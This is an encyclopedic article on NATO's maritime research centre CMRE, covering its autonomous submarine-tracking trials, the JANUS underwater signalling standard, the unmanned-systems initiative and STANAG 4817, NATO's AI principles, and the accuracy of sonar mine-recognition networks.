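# NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) and the alliance's policies on AI and unmanned vessels

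## What CMRE is, who pays for it, and how its autonomy research began

The Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) is the maritime research laboratory of NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European countries. It is based in the naval port of La Spezia, in north-western Italy, and operates two research ships, *Alliance* and *Leonardo*. Its scientists work on sonar, oceanography, surface and underwater robots, and software that detects mines or suspicious ships in sensor data. Since 2018 NATO has adopted an initiative in which thirteen allies agreed to cooperate on crewless vessels, and strategies on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2021 and 2024. CMRE's research on autonomy is older than these policies and grew out of the laboratory's original job of finding submarines.

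### From the SACLANT centre to CMRE

In the late 1950s Soviet submarines were improving, and NATO wanted a multinational centre to research ways to counter them. According to Ranelli's *NURC*, a 2008 history written from inside the laboratory, the Supreme Allied Commander Atlantic (SACLANT) approved the plan in June 1958. The US defense secretary supplied the start-up money, and Italy offered premises in its La Spezia naval base. The SACLANT ASW Research Centre opened there on 2 May 1959 to give the commander and the allied navies scientific advice on anti-submarine warfare (ASW).

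The laboratory's research then widened. According to CMRE's timeline, the staff turned in the 1970s to shallow coastal water, where sound behaves differently from the open ocean. In 1987 the laboratory became the SACLANT Undersea Research Centre, and in the 1990s it worked on low-frequency active sonar against submarines and high-frequency acoustics against mines. It was renamed the NATO Undersea Research Centre (NURC) in 2003 according to the timeline, or 2005 according to Ranelli. As NURC, it took up underwater autonomy, including on-board intelligence and cooperation between vehicles. According to SeaDataNet, a marine data network, the North Atlantic Council established CMRE in its present form on 1 July 2012 as part of the NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO).

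### Authority and money

The North Atlantic Council, where all the allies sit, is NATO's top political body. The STO works under its authority through the Military Committee and the Conference of National Armaments Directors, and CMRE is an executive body of the STO. CMRE's *Annual report 2025*, which sets out this chain of command, does not include Allied Command Transformation (ACT), the NATO command that prepares future capabilities.

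The laboratory, then called NURC, used to report to the commander of Allied Command Transformation (ACT) and was paid for from NATO common funds, according to a notice in its 2012 reprint of Kemna, Hamilton and colleagues (2011), *Adaptive autonomous underwater vehicles for littoral surveillance*. ACT is now its largest customer by far. CMRE's *Financial Overview* describes a customer-funded organisation that aims to break even and gets more than 80% of its annual revenue from ACT. That revenue averaged €26 million between 2018 and 2022 and exceeded €35 million in both 2023 and 2024. At the end of 2025 the laboratory employed 155 NATO civilians.

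The annual report lists a funding body for each programme. The entries below come from CMRE's *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies for Autonomous Anti-Submarine Warfare*, *Maritime Unmanned Systems Enablers* and *Interoperability Technology Demonstrations*.

| Funder | Work in 2025 |
|---|---|
| ACT | Autonomous anti-submarine warfare; standards and simulation for unmanned systems; demonstrations at exercises |
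| ACT and the STO's Office of the Chief Scientist | Quantum communication, navigation and computing |
| Allied Maritime Command (MARCOM), which commands NATO's standing naval forces | Interoperability tests; support for the ship-monitoring tool Mainsail; analysis of minehunting trials |
| SHAPE, NATO's operational headquarters | Study of quantum keys for secure underwater communication |
| SHAPE and NATO's counter-terrorism programme | Bold Machina, an experiment with special forces |
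| NATO headquarters, Defence Investment Division | A war game on crewless maritime systems |
| Italian Ministry of Defence | CHOBIN, a simulator for testing underwater vehicles |
| Defence Research and Development Canada | Studies of uncrewed anti-submarine systems, with a focus on the Arctic |
| Pennsylvania State University, Applied Research Laboratory | Three Octave Research Array |

Industry also brings in revenue, though the *Financial Overview* gives neither companies nor sums.

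Under these terms, CMRE can choose its methods and propose projects, but it needs a customer before it can run a programme of any size. In CHOBIN, for example, the Italian Navy's test centre specified the priorities and requirements, and CMRE staff implemented them. NATO approves the overhead rate that CMRE includes in its prices. CMRE (2024) reported in its newsletter that an STO strategy group met in La Spezia in June 2024 to discuss the laboratory's priorities and programme of work. CMRE cannot oblige a navy to use what it builds. So when a CMRE project fits a NATO policy, the most likely link is ACT's decision to pay for it, and anyone looking for evidence of that link needs to check what ACT ordered as well as what CMRE published.

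### Why underwater vehicles need autonomy

An aerial drone can use radio to stream video to its pilot and get its position from satellites, but radio fades quickly in water. Light travels somewhat farther and can carry high data rates, though only to about 100 metres, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Underwater Robots Learn a New Language, JANUS*. Most underwater systems therefore use sound beyond a few tens of metres.

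*Comparative Analysis of Throughput Maximization Strategies in Underwater Acoustic Networks* (Cosimo, Montanari and colleagues, 2024) lists water temperature, salinity and vehicle movement among the factors that change an underwater acoustic link from moment to moment. Echoes from the surface and the seabed also arrive late and overlap with the signal. JANUS, the NATO signalling standard that CMRE developed, carries at most 125 bits per second. At that rate, a one-megabyte sonar image would take almost 18 hours to send. Other acoustic methods are faster, but according to *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026), underwater sound still offers several orders of magnitude less bandwidth over a given distance than radio, laser or fibre links. Messages are also delayed because sound takes about two seconds to travel three kilometres.

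An operator cannot steer a vehicle in detail through a link like that. Under *remote control*, a person sends each command. Under *automation*, the machine carries out a fixed routine, such as sailing round a rectangle until its battery runs low. Under *autonomy*, the machine selects its own actions based on what its sensors pick up, within a task that people have set. *Machine learning* is a separate concept, a way of making software in which an algorithm derives a rule from example data instead of a programmer writing it. A remotely controlled vehicle can carry learned software that labels objects on the operator's screen, and an autonomous vehicle may contain no machine learning. CMRE's early submarine trackers were autonomous but did not use machine learning.

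### Tracking submarines with underwater vehicles

The best-documented of those trackers went to sea south of Elba in July and August 2010, in a trial named GLINT10. Kemna and colleagues used a 4.3-metre vehicle that could run for seven hours at 1.2 metres per second, roughly walking pace. It towed a line of 32 underwater microphones (hydrophones).

A separate sound source, tethered to the seabed, sent out a one-second sweep every 12 seconds. The vehicle listened for echoes and sent out no sonar signals itself. Its computer combined the hydrophone signals to listen in many directions at once, compared the sound from each direction with a copy of the sweep, and kept the peaks that stood out from the noise. Each peak was a *contact*, with a bearing and a range. A Kalman filter then joined successive contacts into *tracks* by predicting where an object should be next and correcting the prediction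 with every new measurement.

A straight line of hydrophones can't distinguish sounds on its left from sounds on its right, so every contact appears twice, once on each side. To identify the real one, the software waited for 15 updates from the tracker and then turned the vehicle by 30 degrees. When the array turns, the real contact stays where it is but its mirror image jumps, so the tracker should lose the image. The vehicle sent its tracks by acoustic modem to the command centre aboard *Alliance*, which required sending far less data than the recordings used to produce them.

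Then came the part that makes the system autonomous. Four times a second the software went through all possible headings in half-degree steps and calculated how uncertain the target's position would be at the next ping. It favoured the heading with the highest value of

1 / (σx² + σy²),

where σx² and σy² are the variances of the estimated position along two horizontal axes. Other routines held speed and depth, limited sharp turns and guarded against collisions. Because a towed array measures direction best when sound arrives from the side, the calculation mostly amounted to keeping the target abeam. The vehicle circled a stationary target, and when a faster one came past it ran parallel for a while and then curved away.

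Kemna and colleagues counted how often, out of 149 updates in each run, the vehicle was following a track that lay mostly within 500 metres of the target:

| Run | Updates on target | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary target, run 1 | 144 | 96.64% |
| Stationary target, run 2 | 133 | 89.26% |
| Stationary target, run 3 | 149 | 100% |
| Moving target | 149 | 100% |

A configuration error cut off the array's heading data in run 1. In run 2, the echo was so loud that it spoiled the software's estimate of background noise, so the team turned the echo down.

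They could turn it down because the target was an echo repeater, a device lowered from *Leonardo* that recorded each ping and played it back amplified. The software ranked tracks by loudness and length, and Kemna and colleagues expected that scheme to be inadequate against a real submarine. The tracker also formed between 36 and 40 separate tracks in each stationary run at sea, compared with an average of about four in simulation. The percentages from four runs against a loud artificial echo are therefore weak evidence of the odds of catching a submarine, but the runs do establish that a small vehicle could carry out the whole process, from receiving an echo to changing course, without an operator.

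In GLINT10, only one vehicle did the tracking at a time. By October 2017, CMRE was working off the Ligurian coast with almost 20 fixed and mobile nodes, some crewed and some uncrewed. *Interoperability Among Unmanned Maritime Vehicles* describes this as the laboratory's first dedicated trial period with NATO's standing forces. Before that, it had worked on the margins of naval exercises.

Without satellite navigation, each vehicle in a network has only an uncertain estimate of its own position, and any error in that estimate carries over to the target's position. *Cooperative Localization and Multitarget Tracking in Agent Networks with the Sum-Product Algorithm* (Brambilla, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021) estimates both positions together, using the vehicles' navigation data, the signals that pass between them and the echoes from surrounding objects. An echo from a target can then improve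 the estimate of where the vehicles are. In simulation, the joint method performed better than estimating the positions separately, and the team also applied it to data that CMRE's vehicles had collected at sea in 2018. The computing load grows in proportion to the number of transmitter–receiver pairs and with the square of the number of targets. The method is centralised, so all measurements have to reach one computer, which is difficult over a slow acoustic link. Brambilla and colleagues left a distributed version to later work.

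*Passive Multi-Sensor Fusion for Tracking Underwater Targets* (2024) reports that during exercises in Portugal in September 2022, two seabed nodes and two underwater vehicles that listened without sending sonar pings supplied measurements for tracking in near real time.

The current programme, which ACT funds, continues this research. CMRE justifies it by citing Russia's investment in stealthier submarines and the decline of allied anti-submarine forces after 1989. The work covers new sensors with AI-enabled signal processing, cooperation among vehicles, and calculations of how best to combine them with crewed ships. Machine learning is now an established part of the work, and the 2025 studies for Canada included neural networks for classifying sonar contacts. In June 2025, CMRE sent a network of unmanned systems to the Baltic to support NATO's patrols there.

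COLD 25 belongs to the same programme. CMRE had scheduled an earlier sea trial, COLD '24, off Elba for November 2024. An Italian Navy submarine took part in COLD 25, and Rear Admiral Milazzo, who commands Italy's submarine forces, said the trial allowed emerging technologies to be assessed in operationally relevant conditions. His statement doesn't specify whether the submarine served as the target. If it did, it was a clear advance on an amplified echo. CMRE's public account gives no date, place, detection ranges or false-alarm rates, so outsiders cannot compare COLD 25 with the figures from 2010. Some of this information may be in the printed annual report, which CMRE (2026) distributed at a higher classification to members of NATO's Science and Technology Board.

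### JANUS, a common signal under water

Vehicles that share contacts need a signal that all of them can decode. Before 2017, NATO's underwater standards covered analogue voice, Morse and distress calls. NATO's *Digital Underwater Signalling Standard for Network Node Discovery & Interoperability* (2017) explains that digital modems from different makers could not communicate with each other. CMRE spent about ten years developing JANUS, a digital signalling standard that would let them do so. The allies recognised it as NATO standard STANAG 4748 on 24 March 2017. NATO describes three uses: contacting a device in a common format, announcing a device's presence, and letting a group of devices organise themselves into a network. The standard is open to civilian and non-NATO equipment.

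JANUS sends each bit as one of two tones and hops between 13 pairs of tones from one bit to the next, so a late echo of one bit falls on different frequencies from the bit that follows. This makes transmission slower. In the fastest band, each tone lasts 4 milliseconds, which gives 250 tones a second. Error correction takes up half of them, leaving the 125 bits per second mentioned above.

Sea tests confirm that JANUS trades efficiency for reliability. *Experimenting Various JANUS Frequency Bands with the Subsea Software-Defined Acoustic Modem* (Montanari, Marin and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in the Gulf of La Spezia that sent 100 short packets from each position. Almost all of them arrived in three standard bands at distances up to 2.8 kilometres, the most the gulf allowed. In the busy port of Chioggia, with a weaker transmitter and a non-standard band, the link worked perfectly at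 500 metres but failed completely at one kilometre. When Cosimo and colleagues compared JANUS with a common faster method, JANUS delivered a larger share of its packets but used 3 to 30 times as much energy for each bit sent. The gap narrowed when they counted only the bits that arrived. JANUS therefore suits battery-powered vehicles when they have short messages that must get through.

NATO revised the standard, *Digital Underwater Signalling Standard for Network Node Discovery & Interoperability*, in February 2024, expanding it from 38 pages to 108. Its catalogue entry does not list the changes, but other descriptions suggest that the revision added frequency bands. Li and Zheng, in *Experimental Evaluation of JANUS Fast Modes in Very High Acoustic Frequency Bands*, give the standard a single nominal band, from 9.44 to 13.6 kilohertz. Cosimo and colleagues, who cite the 2024 text, count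 five bands between 4.96 and 31.25 kilohertz. Lower frequencies generally travel farther and higher ones carry more data, so more bands would let users choose between range and data rate. In 2025 CMRE set up and led a JANUS Support Team to promote common underwater communications among the allies.

JANUS lets two vehicles from different navies find each other and exchange a few bytes, but it does not define a full network or the content of the messages. Navies also need a shared command format to give another country's vehicle a task and understand its report, and NATO has been developing a separate standard for this, STANAG 4817.

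## The 2018 Maritime Unmanned Systems initiative and the common standard for controlling drones

On 3 October 2018 the defence ministers of the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece, Turkey, Poland, Norway, Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands signed a declaration of intent to cooperate on maritime unmanned systems (MUS), which are uncrewed vehicles that work on, under or above the sea. NATO (2018) expected these systems to make navies better at clearing mines and tracking submarines, and joint development to save the allies money. The resulting MUS initiative is now closely linked to STANAG 4817, the shared command format.

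### What the ministers signed

NATO's *Maritime Unmanned Systems (MUS)* (2020) describes a declaration of intent as an "initial non-binding document" in which participants express their will to explore a subject further. The 2018 declaration therefore did not oblige anyone to buy a vehicle, pay into a fund or adopt a standard. B2's *Thirteen NATO countries will cooperate on maritime drones* (2018) called the initiative an "umbrella" for overseeing other projects. The initiative's programme covered information sharing, policy, standardisation, doctrine, experimentation, logistics and training, and acquisition. Even under acquisition, the participants undertook only to explore prototypes and purchases and to talk to industry.

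The standardisation goal was more ambitious. NATO gave the example of an Italian drone taking off from a German frigate, sending data to a US aircraft and ending its mission on a French destroyer.

Binding terms were to follow in a memorandum of understanding (MOU), which NATO scheduled for 2021. By July 2021, NATO's *Maritime Unmanned Systems (MUS)* (2021) gave the target as "2021+". The participants probably never signed one. NATO's *Multinational capability delivery*, a web page updated on 29 October 2026, describes an MOU as the normal second step for such projects and mentions recent ones on cloud software and critical raw materials, but none for the MUS initiative. However, it lists the initiative as "Delivering" and credits it with an annual exercise and with work that a permanent NATO group has since taken over.

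France joined the initiative on 11 April 2019, as NATO (2019) announced. The initiative's innovation advisory board was created in May 2020 according to both factsheets, but in 2019 according to NATO (2021). The board's members included a Coca-Cola marketing executive and a former foreign minister. Canada, Romania and Australia joined the initiative on 20 November 2020, bringing the total to 17 members. Australia was the first partner country from outside the Euro-Atlantic area to join one of NATO's multinational equipment projects, according to NATO (2020). The 2026 page still lists 17 members, but Bulgaria appears in place of Romania, without explanation.

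### A permanent group for all allies

The permanent group is the Joint Capability Group on Maritime Unmanned Systems. Its chairman, Craig Sawyer of the US Department of the Navy, describes it as an extension of the 2018 initiative that became a full joint capability group in 2024. In *Surface Unmanned Systems and the Role of Autonomy’s Effect*, Sawyer says all 32 allies belong to it, along with Australia and New Zealand. The group works under the national armaments directors, the officials responsible for buying military equipment. A NATO (2025) committee chart lists it alongside an experimentation team, the innovation advisory board and the team that looks after STANAG 4817.

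The voluntary 2018 initiative became a standing committee, which gave the work a permanent organization without the binding MOU. Countries still decide for themselves what to buy.

CMRE did sign on to one project linked to the group, the anti-submarine barrier, which the United Kingdom has led since 2020. The project aims to detect submarines by combining existing equipment with crewless systems from several navies. Navy Times' *NATO allies ready sea drones for the task of repelling enemy warships* (2024) lists twelve other participating countries, including Italy, the United States and Australia. Sawyer names Allied Maritime Command (MARCOM) as a signatory stakeholder alongside CMRE and divides the work into five packages, which cover concepts, doctrine, ways to judge technical maturity, and command and interoperability. The plan was to deliver a demonstrator at the 2025 edition of REPMUS,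 the initiative's annual exercise in Portugal.

### REPMUS and Dynamic Messenger

The Portuguese Navy leads the exercise REPMUS (Robotic Experimentation and Prototyping with Maritime Unmanned Systems) from the Tróia peninsula, south of Lisbon. NATO counts the September 2019 edition, which involved dozens of underwater, surface and air vehicles, as the first deliverable of the MUS initiative. According to NATO's *Exercise REPMUS 23* (2023), Portugal has held the exercise since 2010 and CMRE first took part in 2014, four years before the ministers signed their declaration. From 2019, the initiative widened and coordinated participation.

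REPMUS has grown quickly since then. In 2023 it involved more than 1,400 people and over 90 unmanned systems, including more than 40 aircraft. The 2026 edition ran from 31 August to 25 September with more than 3,700 participants, 300 unmanned systems, 60 companies and representatives of 36 navies, according to NATO (2026).

Participants in REPMUS try out vehicles and experimental tactics on problems such as mine clearance, anti-submarine warfare and the protection of ships. They are not supposed to bring untested inventions. Alan Jaeger, who heads the US delegation to the joint capability group, told companies that REPMUS was not for "experimenting for the first time" (Carnicelli, 2026, *Navy Command Co-Hosts Information Sessions to Encourage U.S. Participation*). The exercise mainly tests whether systems from different countries can carry out a mission together.

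MARCOM runs a separate NATO exercise, Dynamic Messenger, to develop doctrine and procedures for crewless systems and to judge how NATO forces could use them. The exercise was in its second year in 2023, according to *NATO Gains Experience with Unmanned Systems* (Lundquist, 2023). In 2025 it took place immediately after REPMUS in the same waters. A navy might therefore use REPMUS to test whether its drone can work with a foreign control station, and Dynamic Messenger to work out how a task group commander should use that drone.

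CMRE has helped to organise REPMUS as well as bringing its own vehicles. NATO's planning document *Exercise REPMUS 24* (2024) lists CMRE as a co-organiser, and the first of NATO's draft objectives in it is to "drive the development of STANAG 4817". CMRE is also the lead author of that standard's maritime volume. These roles are the clearest public connection between the MUS initiative and the laboratory's research. The connection comes from an exercise plan and a drafting job that Allied Command Transformation (ACT) pays for, since the 2018 declaration gave CMRE no duties.

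### One standard in place of many adapters

A drone usually comes with its own control software, which uses its maker's format for positions, tasks and sensor reports. To work with another navy's control system, it needs an adapter, a piece of software that translates between the two formats. If there are *n* types of vehicle and *m* control systems, and every vehicle must work with every system, the navies need

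n × m adapters.

With a common standard, each vehicle type and each control system needs only one translator, to and from the shared format. The total becomes

n + m.

Nine control systems worked together at REPMUS 2026. If they had to handle 30 types of vehicle, direct translation would require 270 adapters, while a common standard would require 39. Each additional vehicle type would need nine more adapters with direct translation, but only one with the standard. With two vehicle types and two control systems, both methods need four adapters, so the standard reduces the number only as fleets grow. Sawyer made the same argument to Navy Times: "we will never be able to manage thousands of assets as individual cases".

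A standard reduces the number of translators, but any of the 270 pairings of vehicle and control system in the example may still fail if two programming teams interpret a field differently or leave out different optional parts. NATO's definition of a STANAG also allows countries to implement a standard "in whole or in part, with or without reservation", as Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO’s MUS jigsaw* (2025) notes. Two navies can therefore both accept the standard and still have trouble exchanging a particular command.

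STANAG 4817 deals with command and control, which means assigning tasks to forces and receiving their reports. Its drafters first concentrated on exchanges between higher-level command systems, then added tasks for individual vehicles and the reports they send back. The standard covers air, land and sea, and CMRE leads work on Volume III, which is for maritime systems. Sawyer's plan for 2024 was to merge several data models into one, build a reference implementation and add services such as chat. A data model defines what a message contains and what each item means, for example whether a depth is measured from the surface or from the seabed. A reference implementation is working software that other developers can compare with their own.

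In October 2025 Janes described the standard as in the final stages of development, ahead of possible ratification. *Interoperability of Armed Forces Unmanned Systems*, published when the standard's text was not yet public, found no NATO standard in force that covered unmanned systems on land, at sea and in the air together.

CMRE has implemented the latest draft of the standard in its own software, C3MRE (Command, Control and Communications for Maritime Robotic Exploitation), a set of services that connects vehicles and sensors to NATO's command systems. Developing the standard and the software together means that a rule that doesn't work in code or at sea can go back to the drafting team before allies ratify it. But if the same laboratory writes both, they may share assumptions that another developer would not make, so tests with software from other countries are more useful than CMRE's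 tests of its own.

### One position report, from vehicle to headquarters

Suppose an underwater vehicle is on patrol during Dynamic Messenger. Its navigation software estimates its position, course and speed, and records the time. The time matters because the vehicle keeps moving. At 1.2 metres per second, the speed of CMRE's submarine tracker in 2010, it would travel 72 metres in a minute. The vehicle then sends this information by sound to a nearby relay, or waits until it surfaces and sends it by radio.

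On the surface, the vehicle's control station or a gateway beside it converts the report into the STANAG 4817 format. C3MRE then passes the report, along with any contacts the vehicle has found, to the NATO command systems that produce the common operational picture, a shared map of friendly units, other ships and possible threats. In the 2025 exercise, CMRE also copied the data to the Coalition Shared Data database, where staff with access could view it. NATO's communications agency leads the database project.

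The common format preserves the meaning of a report but does not improve its accuracy. If the vehicle has drifted 300 metres from its estimated position, headquarters will see a correctly formatted symbol 300 metres out of place.

### The tests of 2025

CMRE tested its software first on networks and then at sea. It began at CWIX, ACT's annual exercise for checking whether the digital systems of NATO and its members can exchange information. At CWIX in 2025, CMRE ran C3MRE with simulated data and live data from the Baltic. The live data included merchant ships' automatic identification signals and data from dozens of assets, including *Alliance*, CMRE's own vehicles and the crewless systems of Task Force X, a NATO experiment then under way. Live data is a harder test than simulated data because real reports can arrive late, stop without warning or contain unexpected values.

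In September CMRE took the version of the standard developed at CWIX to REPMUS and Dynamic Messenger. C3MRE gave MARCOM's staff a common operational picture for both exercises, with more than 200 vehicles and sensors connected and several thousand messages a minute. CMRE reports that in three events at Dynamic Messenger, every autonomous system in the exercise area sent its position, course, speed and contacts to NATO's command systems.

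Even if "several thousand" means only 3,000, each of the 200 nodes would have sent a message every four seconds on average. A slow acoustic link could hardly carry messages that often from many vehicles at once, so most of the traffic probably came by radio from surface craft, aircraft and other equipment above the water. The total is good evidence that C3MRE can handle a large mixed force, but weaker evidence that it can handle a large group of submerged vehicles.

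CMRE's account gives no figures for lost or late messages, or for connections that staff had to repair by hand. It also describes reports from vehicles in more detail than commands to them. C3MRE supported links for commanding vehicles under STANAG 4817, but CMRE does not describe one navy's operator taking over another navy's vehicle mid-mission, which NATO's 2020 example of the Italian drone and the German frigate would require.

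These tests also do not measure how well the vehicles made decisions, no matter how many nodes they connect. A vehicle that mistakes a rock for a mine can still report it in the correct STANAG 4817 format, and every headquarters on the network will receive the error. To judge the vehicle's decisions, testers need to compare them with what was actually on the seabed, counting missed objects, false alarms and the times an operator had to intervene. CMRE's 2010 submarine trial included a comparison of this kind, because the scientists knew where their artificial target was.

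### Drones on both sides in 2026

Participants in REPMUS 2026 used the common standard in a mock battle. *REPMUS 26* (Lee Willett, 2026) describes how more than 60 crewless boats and aircraft attacked the Portuguese frigate *Bartolomeu Dias* while up to 30 others defended it. The attacking aircraft located the frigate and guided the boats towards it. Nordic and Baltic participants ran the attacking force with Ukraine, whose navy has used crewless boats against Russian ships.

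Nine control systems, some of them national, managed the crewed and uncrewed craft in the exercise. Captain Caldeira de Carvalho, who directs the Portuguese Navy's experimentation centre, said the systems shared one feed and everyone saw the same picture. According to Willett, each system complied with STANAG 4817. The exercise is therefore stronger evidence for the standard than a test of C3MRE alone would be. The organisers did not discuss who won, so the outcome can't be used to judge either side's tactics or autonomy.

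The battle illustrated a concern of the NATO Naval Armaments Group, which advises the alliance on developing and producing naval equipment. In 2026 the group listed capabilities for navies to deliver quickly, either nationally or together. Willett's *The need for speed* (2026) reports that the top item is buying defences against crewless systems faster, and cites the use of such systems in the Black Sea, the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. In 2018 the ministers had presented drones mainly as a tool for their own navies.

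The group is also setting up new procurement methods. Slow adoption is a weakness. In June 2026, Shephard's *Can Portugal solve NATO's uncrewed systems development challenge?* concluded that NATO still had no way to turn this testing into capability across the alliance. The new priority gives navies another reason to finish STANAG 4817, because with some 90 drones around one frigate, the defenders need current position reports from their own craft to avoid shooting at them.

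## NATO's AI strategies of 2021 and 2024, applied to software that recognises mines

The accuracy of a vehicle's mine report depends on the software that examined the sonar image. Such software falls under six principles that NATO adopted in its 2021 AI strategy and kept in the 2024 revision. The principles are political commitments. A certification standard was supposed to turn them into practical checks, but NATO has not announced a finished version. CMRE's research on recognising mines offers a concrete way to work out what the principles require, although the centre's accounts of its 2025 work do not mention them.

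### The 2021 strategy and its six principles

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. It has four aims: to encourage responsible development and use of AI, to adopt AI faster while keeping allied systems interoperable, to protect allied AI technology and the ability to innovate, and to guard against malicious use by states and other groups. The Principles of Responsible Use apply to every type of AI application throughout its life.

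| Principle | What the allies and NATO commit to |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply |
| Responsibility and accountability | Exercise appropriate judgment and care, and keep humans clearly responsible |
| Explainability and traceability | Make applications appropriately understandable and transparent, with review methods and procedures, and with verification and validation by NATO or the ally |
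| Reliability | Give each application explicit, well-defined use cases, and test its safety, security and robustness within them |
| Governability | Keep to the intended functions, with appropriate human-machine interaction, ways to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the ability to disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves |
| Bias mitigation | Take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data sets |

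The list closely resembles five AI ethics principles that the US Defense Department adopted in 2020, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024).

The published text sets up no inspections or penalties, and the principles "do not affect or supersede existing obligations and commitments". Humanitarian law therefore applies to an ally's use of AI just as it did before 2021. An ally that ignores the principles without breaking any law faces no legal consequence under the strategy. NATO did promise one check, a risk or impact assessment before it deploys an AI capability.

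In October 2022 the ministers endorsed an Autonomy Implementation Plan, which extends the principles to "AI-enabled autonomous systems". The plan also calls for regular exercises with autonomous equipment and for "clear pathways" to put it into use responsibly. The principles clearly cover mine recognition that uses machine learning. NATO's public summary does not define what counts as AI, however, so it is unclear whether they also cover a vehicle like CMRE's 2010 submarine tracker, which chose its own course using hand-written rules.

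### The certification standard

The ministers also set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to turn the principles into tools for project teams. Each ally nominates one expert. The board's main products are guidance and a certification standard. The leaders of NATO's own AI projects must periodically assess how well they follow the principles. NATO requires its own organisations to comply with the standard "once issued", while allies can choose whether to use it. The board must also avoid creating "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

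Work on the standard began at the board's first meeting, on 7 February 2023. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, May 2024) listed standards and toolkits among the board's tasks but named no finished standard. NATO's page *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), updated on 9 November, still describes the board as the focal point for responsible AI. Its timeline records the start of work on the standard but not its completion. NATO may have an internal version, but there is no public sign that it met the deadline or has issued the standard since.

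### What changed in 2024

NATO's leaders endorsed the revised strategy in July 2024. NATO kept all six principles and left the four aims largely unchanged. The most prominent addition was generative AI, which NATO wanted to use "as soon as possible". The revision also contains a longer warning about adversaries' use of AI, especially for disinformation, and covers energy consumption and a possible shortage of good public training data.

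The change most relevant to mine recognition is the 2024 revision's new emphasis on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which checks that a system works as specified and suits its purpose. In 2021 NATO wrote only that national test centres "could support" its AI ambition. As Breaking Defense pointed out, the revision goes further and calls for an alliance-wide TEVV landscape that "will utilize" the test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's start-up accelerator. NATO also wants allied test facilities to be able to determine whether forces can use an application safely and in line with the principles. In March 2026 a NATO test range for uncrewed systems in Latvia began its first TEVV campaign.

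The published summary sets no pass marks, so a test centre would still have to decide how many missed mines are too many.

### How a network learns to recognise a mine

CMRE's minehunting vehicle MUSCLE carries a synthetic aperture sonar, which combines the echoes of successive pings as the vehicle moves. This produces a much sharper image of the seabed than a single ping could. An object such as a mine typically appears as a bright patch, where it reflects sound, beside a dark acoustic shadow.

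Gerg and Williams (2018), in *Additional Representations for Improving Synthetic Aperture Sonar Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, used MUSCLE images from thirteen naval exercises, with some funding from ACT. A separate detector first picked out patches of seabed, five metres square, that might contain something of interest. This left more than 56,000 patches, each labelled "target" or "clutter" (a harmless object or piece of seabed).

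A convolutional neural network slides small filters across each image to find patterns, then combines the results into a score *p* between 0 and 1. During training, an algorithm compares the score with the correct label *y*, which is 1 for a target and 0 for clutter, and calculates the error as

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

If the network gives a real target a score of 0.9, the error is about 0.1. If the score is 0.1, the error is about 2.3. The algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's roughly 11,000 parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this over many patches. Clutter outnumbered targets by ten to one in the training images, so Gerg and Williams added flipped and cropped copies of the targets to even out the numbers. Some of the trained network's weights resembled the pattern of a bright patch and a shadow, although nobody had programmed a rule for what a mine looks like.

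The training images came from eight exercises between 2008 and 2013, and the test images from five between 2014 and 2017. The basic network's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen target higher than a randomly chosen piece of clutter, was 0.984. For individual exercises, it ranged from 0.946 to 0.995. One exercise supplied 60% of the test images, so the overall figure mostly reflects the conditions there. The team also used results on the test images to decide when to stop training, which probably inflated the scores slightly.

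In another version of the network, the internal features grouped images by exercise, although nobody had supplied the names of the exercises. Gerg and Williams suggested sediment, seabed texture or differences in signal processing as possible causes. A network that responds to local conditions may perform worse when those conditions change.

The AUC also leaves out any mine that the first detector misses, because that mine never reaches the classifier. *Fully Automated MCM Missions with Heterogeneous Autonomous Assets During REP(MUS)22 and DYMS22* (Pailhas, Furfaro and colleagues, 2023) reports that in CMRE's trials off Portugal in September 2022, the existing detector found only 28% of the targets. A newer method that detects and classifies in one step found 56%. The vehicle's computer could not run the method's eight networks over the full sonar image in real time, so the team ran them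 afterwards.

David Williams, who did much of this work at CMRE before moving to Pennsylvania State University, argued for very small networks. His 2021 paper *On the Use of Tiny Convolutional Neural Networks for Human-Expert-Level Classification Performance* reports that such networks matched or surpassed a human expert on sonar images, with a thousand to a million times fewer parameters than usual.

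In *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026) tried one of these tiny designs on different data from three locations. They trained each network on two locations and tested it on the third. The tiny network scored 55 out of 100 on average precision, a measure of how many alarms are correct as the software is set to raise more of them. The best large network scored about 90. But large networks trained from scratch, without further measures against memorising the training images, scored between 19 and 58. They improved greatly after the team first trained them on ordinary photographs and added those measures.

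A design that reaches expert level on one collection of images can do poorly on another. Williams's comparison with a human expert may still hold, because it used different images. Even the score of 90 is probably optimistic, because Moore and colleagues chose some settings based on how well they worked on the test locations. Targets also appeared in almost a fifth of their images, a far higher share than a minehunter would expect on a real seabed.

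### A thousand objects on the seabed

The share of targets matters because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when mines are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a vehicle examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are mines. On a familiar seabed, the software detects 90% of the mines and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 harmless objects. On an unfamiliar seabed, it detects 70% of the mines and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless objects.

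| | Familiar seabed | Unfamiliar seabed |
|---|---|---|
| Mines found | 9 | 7 |
| Mines missed | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms | about 50 | about 149 |
| Share of alarms that are mines | about 15% | about 4.5% |

If *m* is the share of objects that are mines, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

m d / [m d + (1 − m) f].

Overall accuracy would be a misleading measure here. On the familiar seabed the software classifies about 95% of objects correctly, but a program that labelled every object harmless would score 99% without finding any mines.

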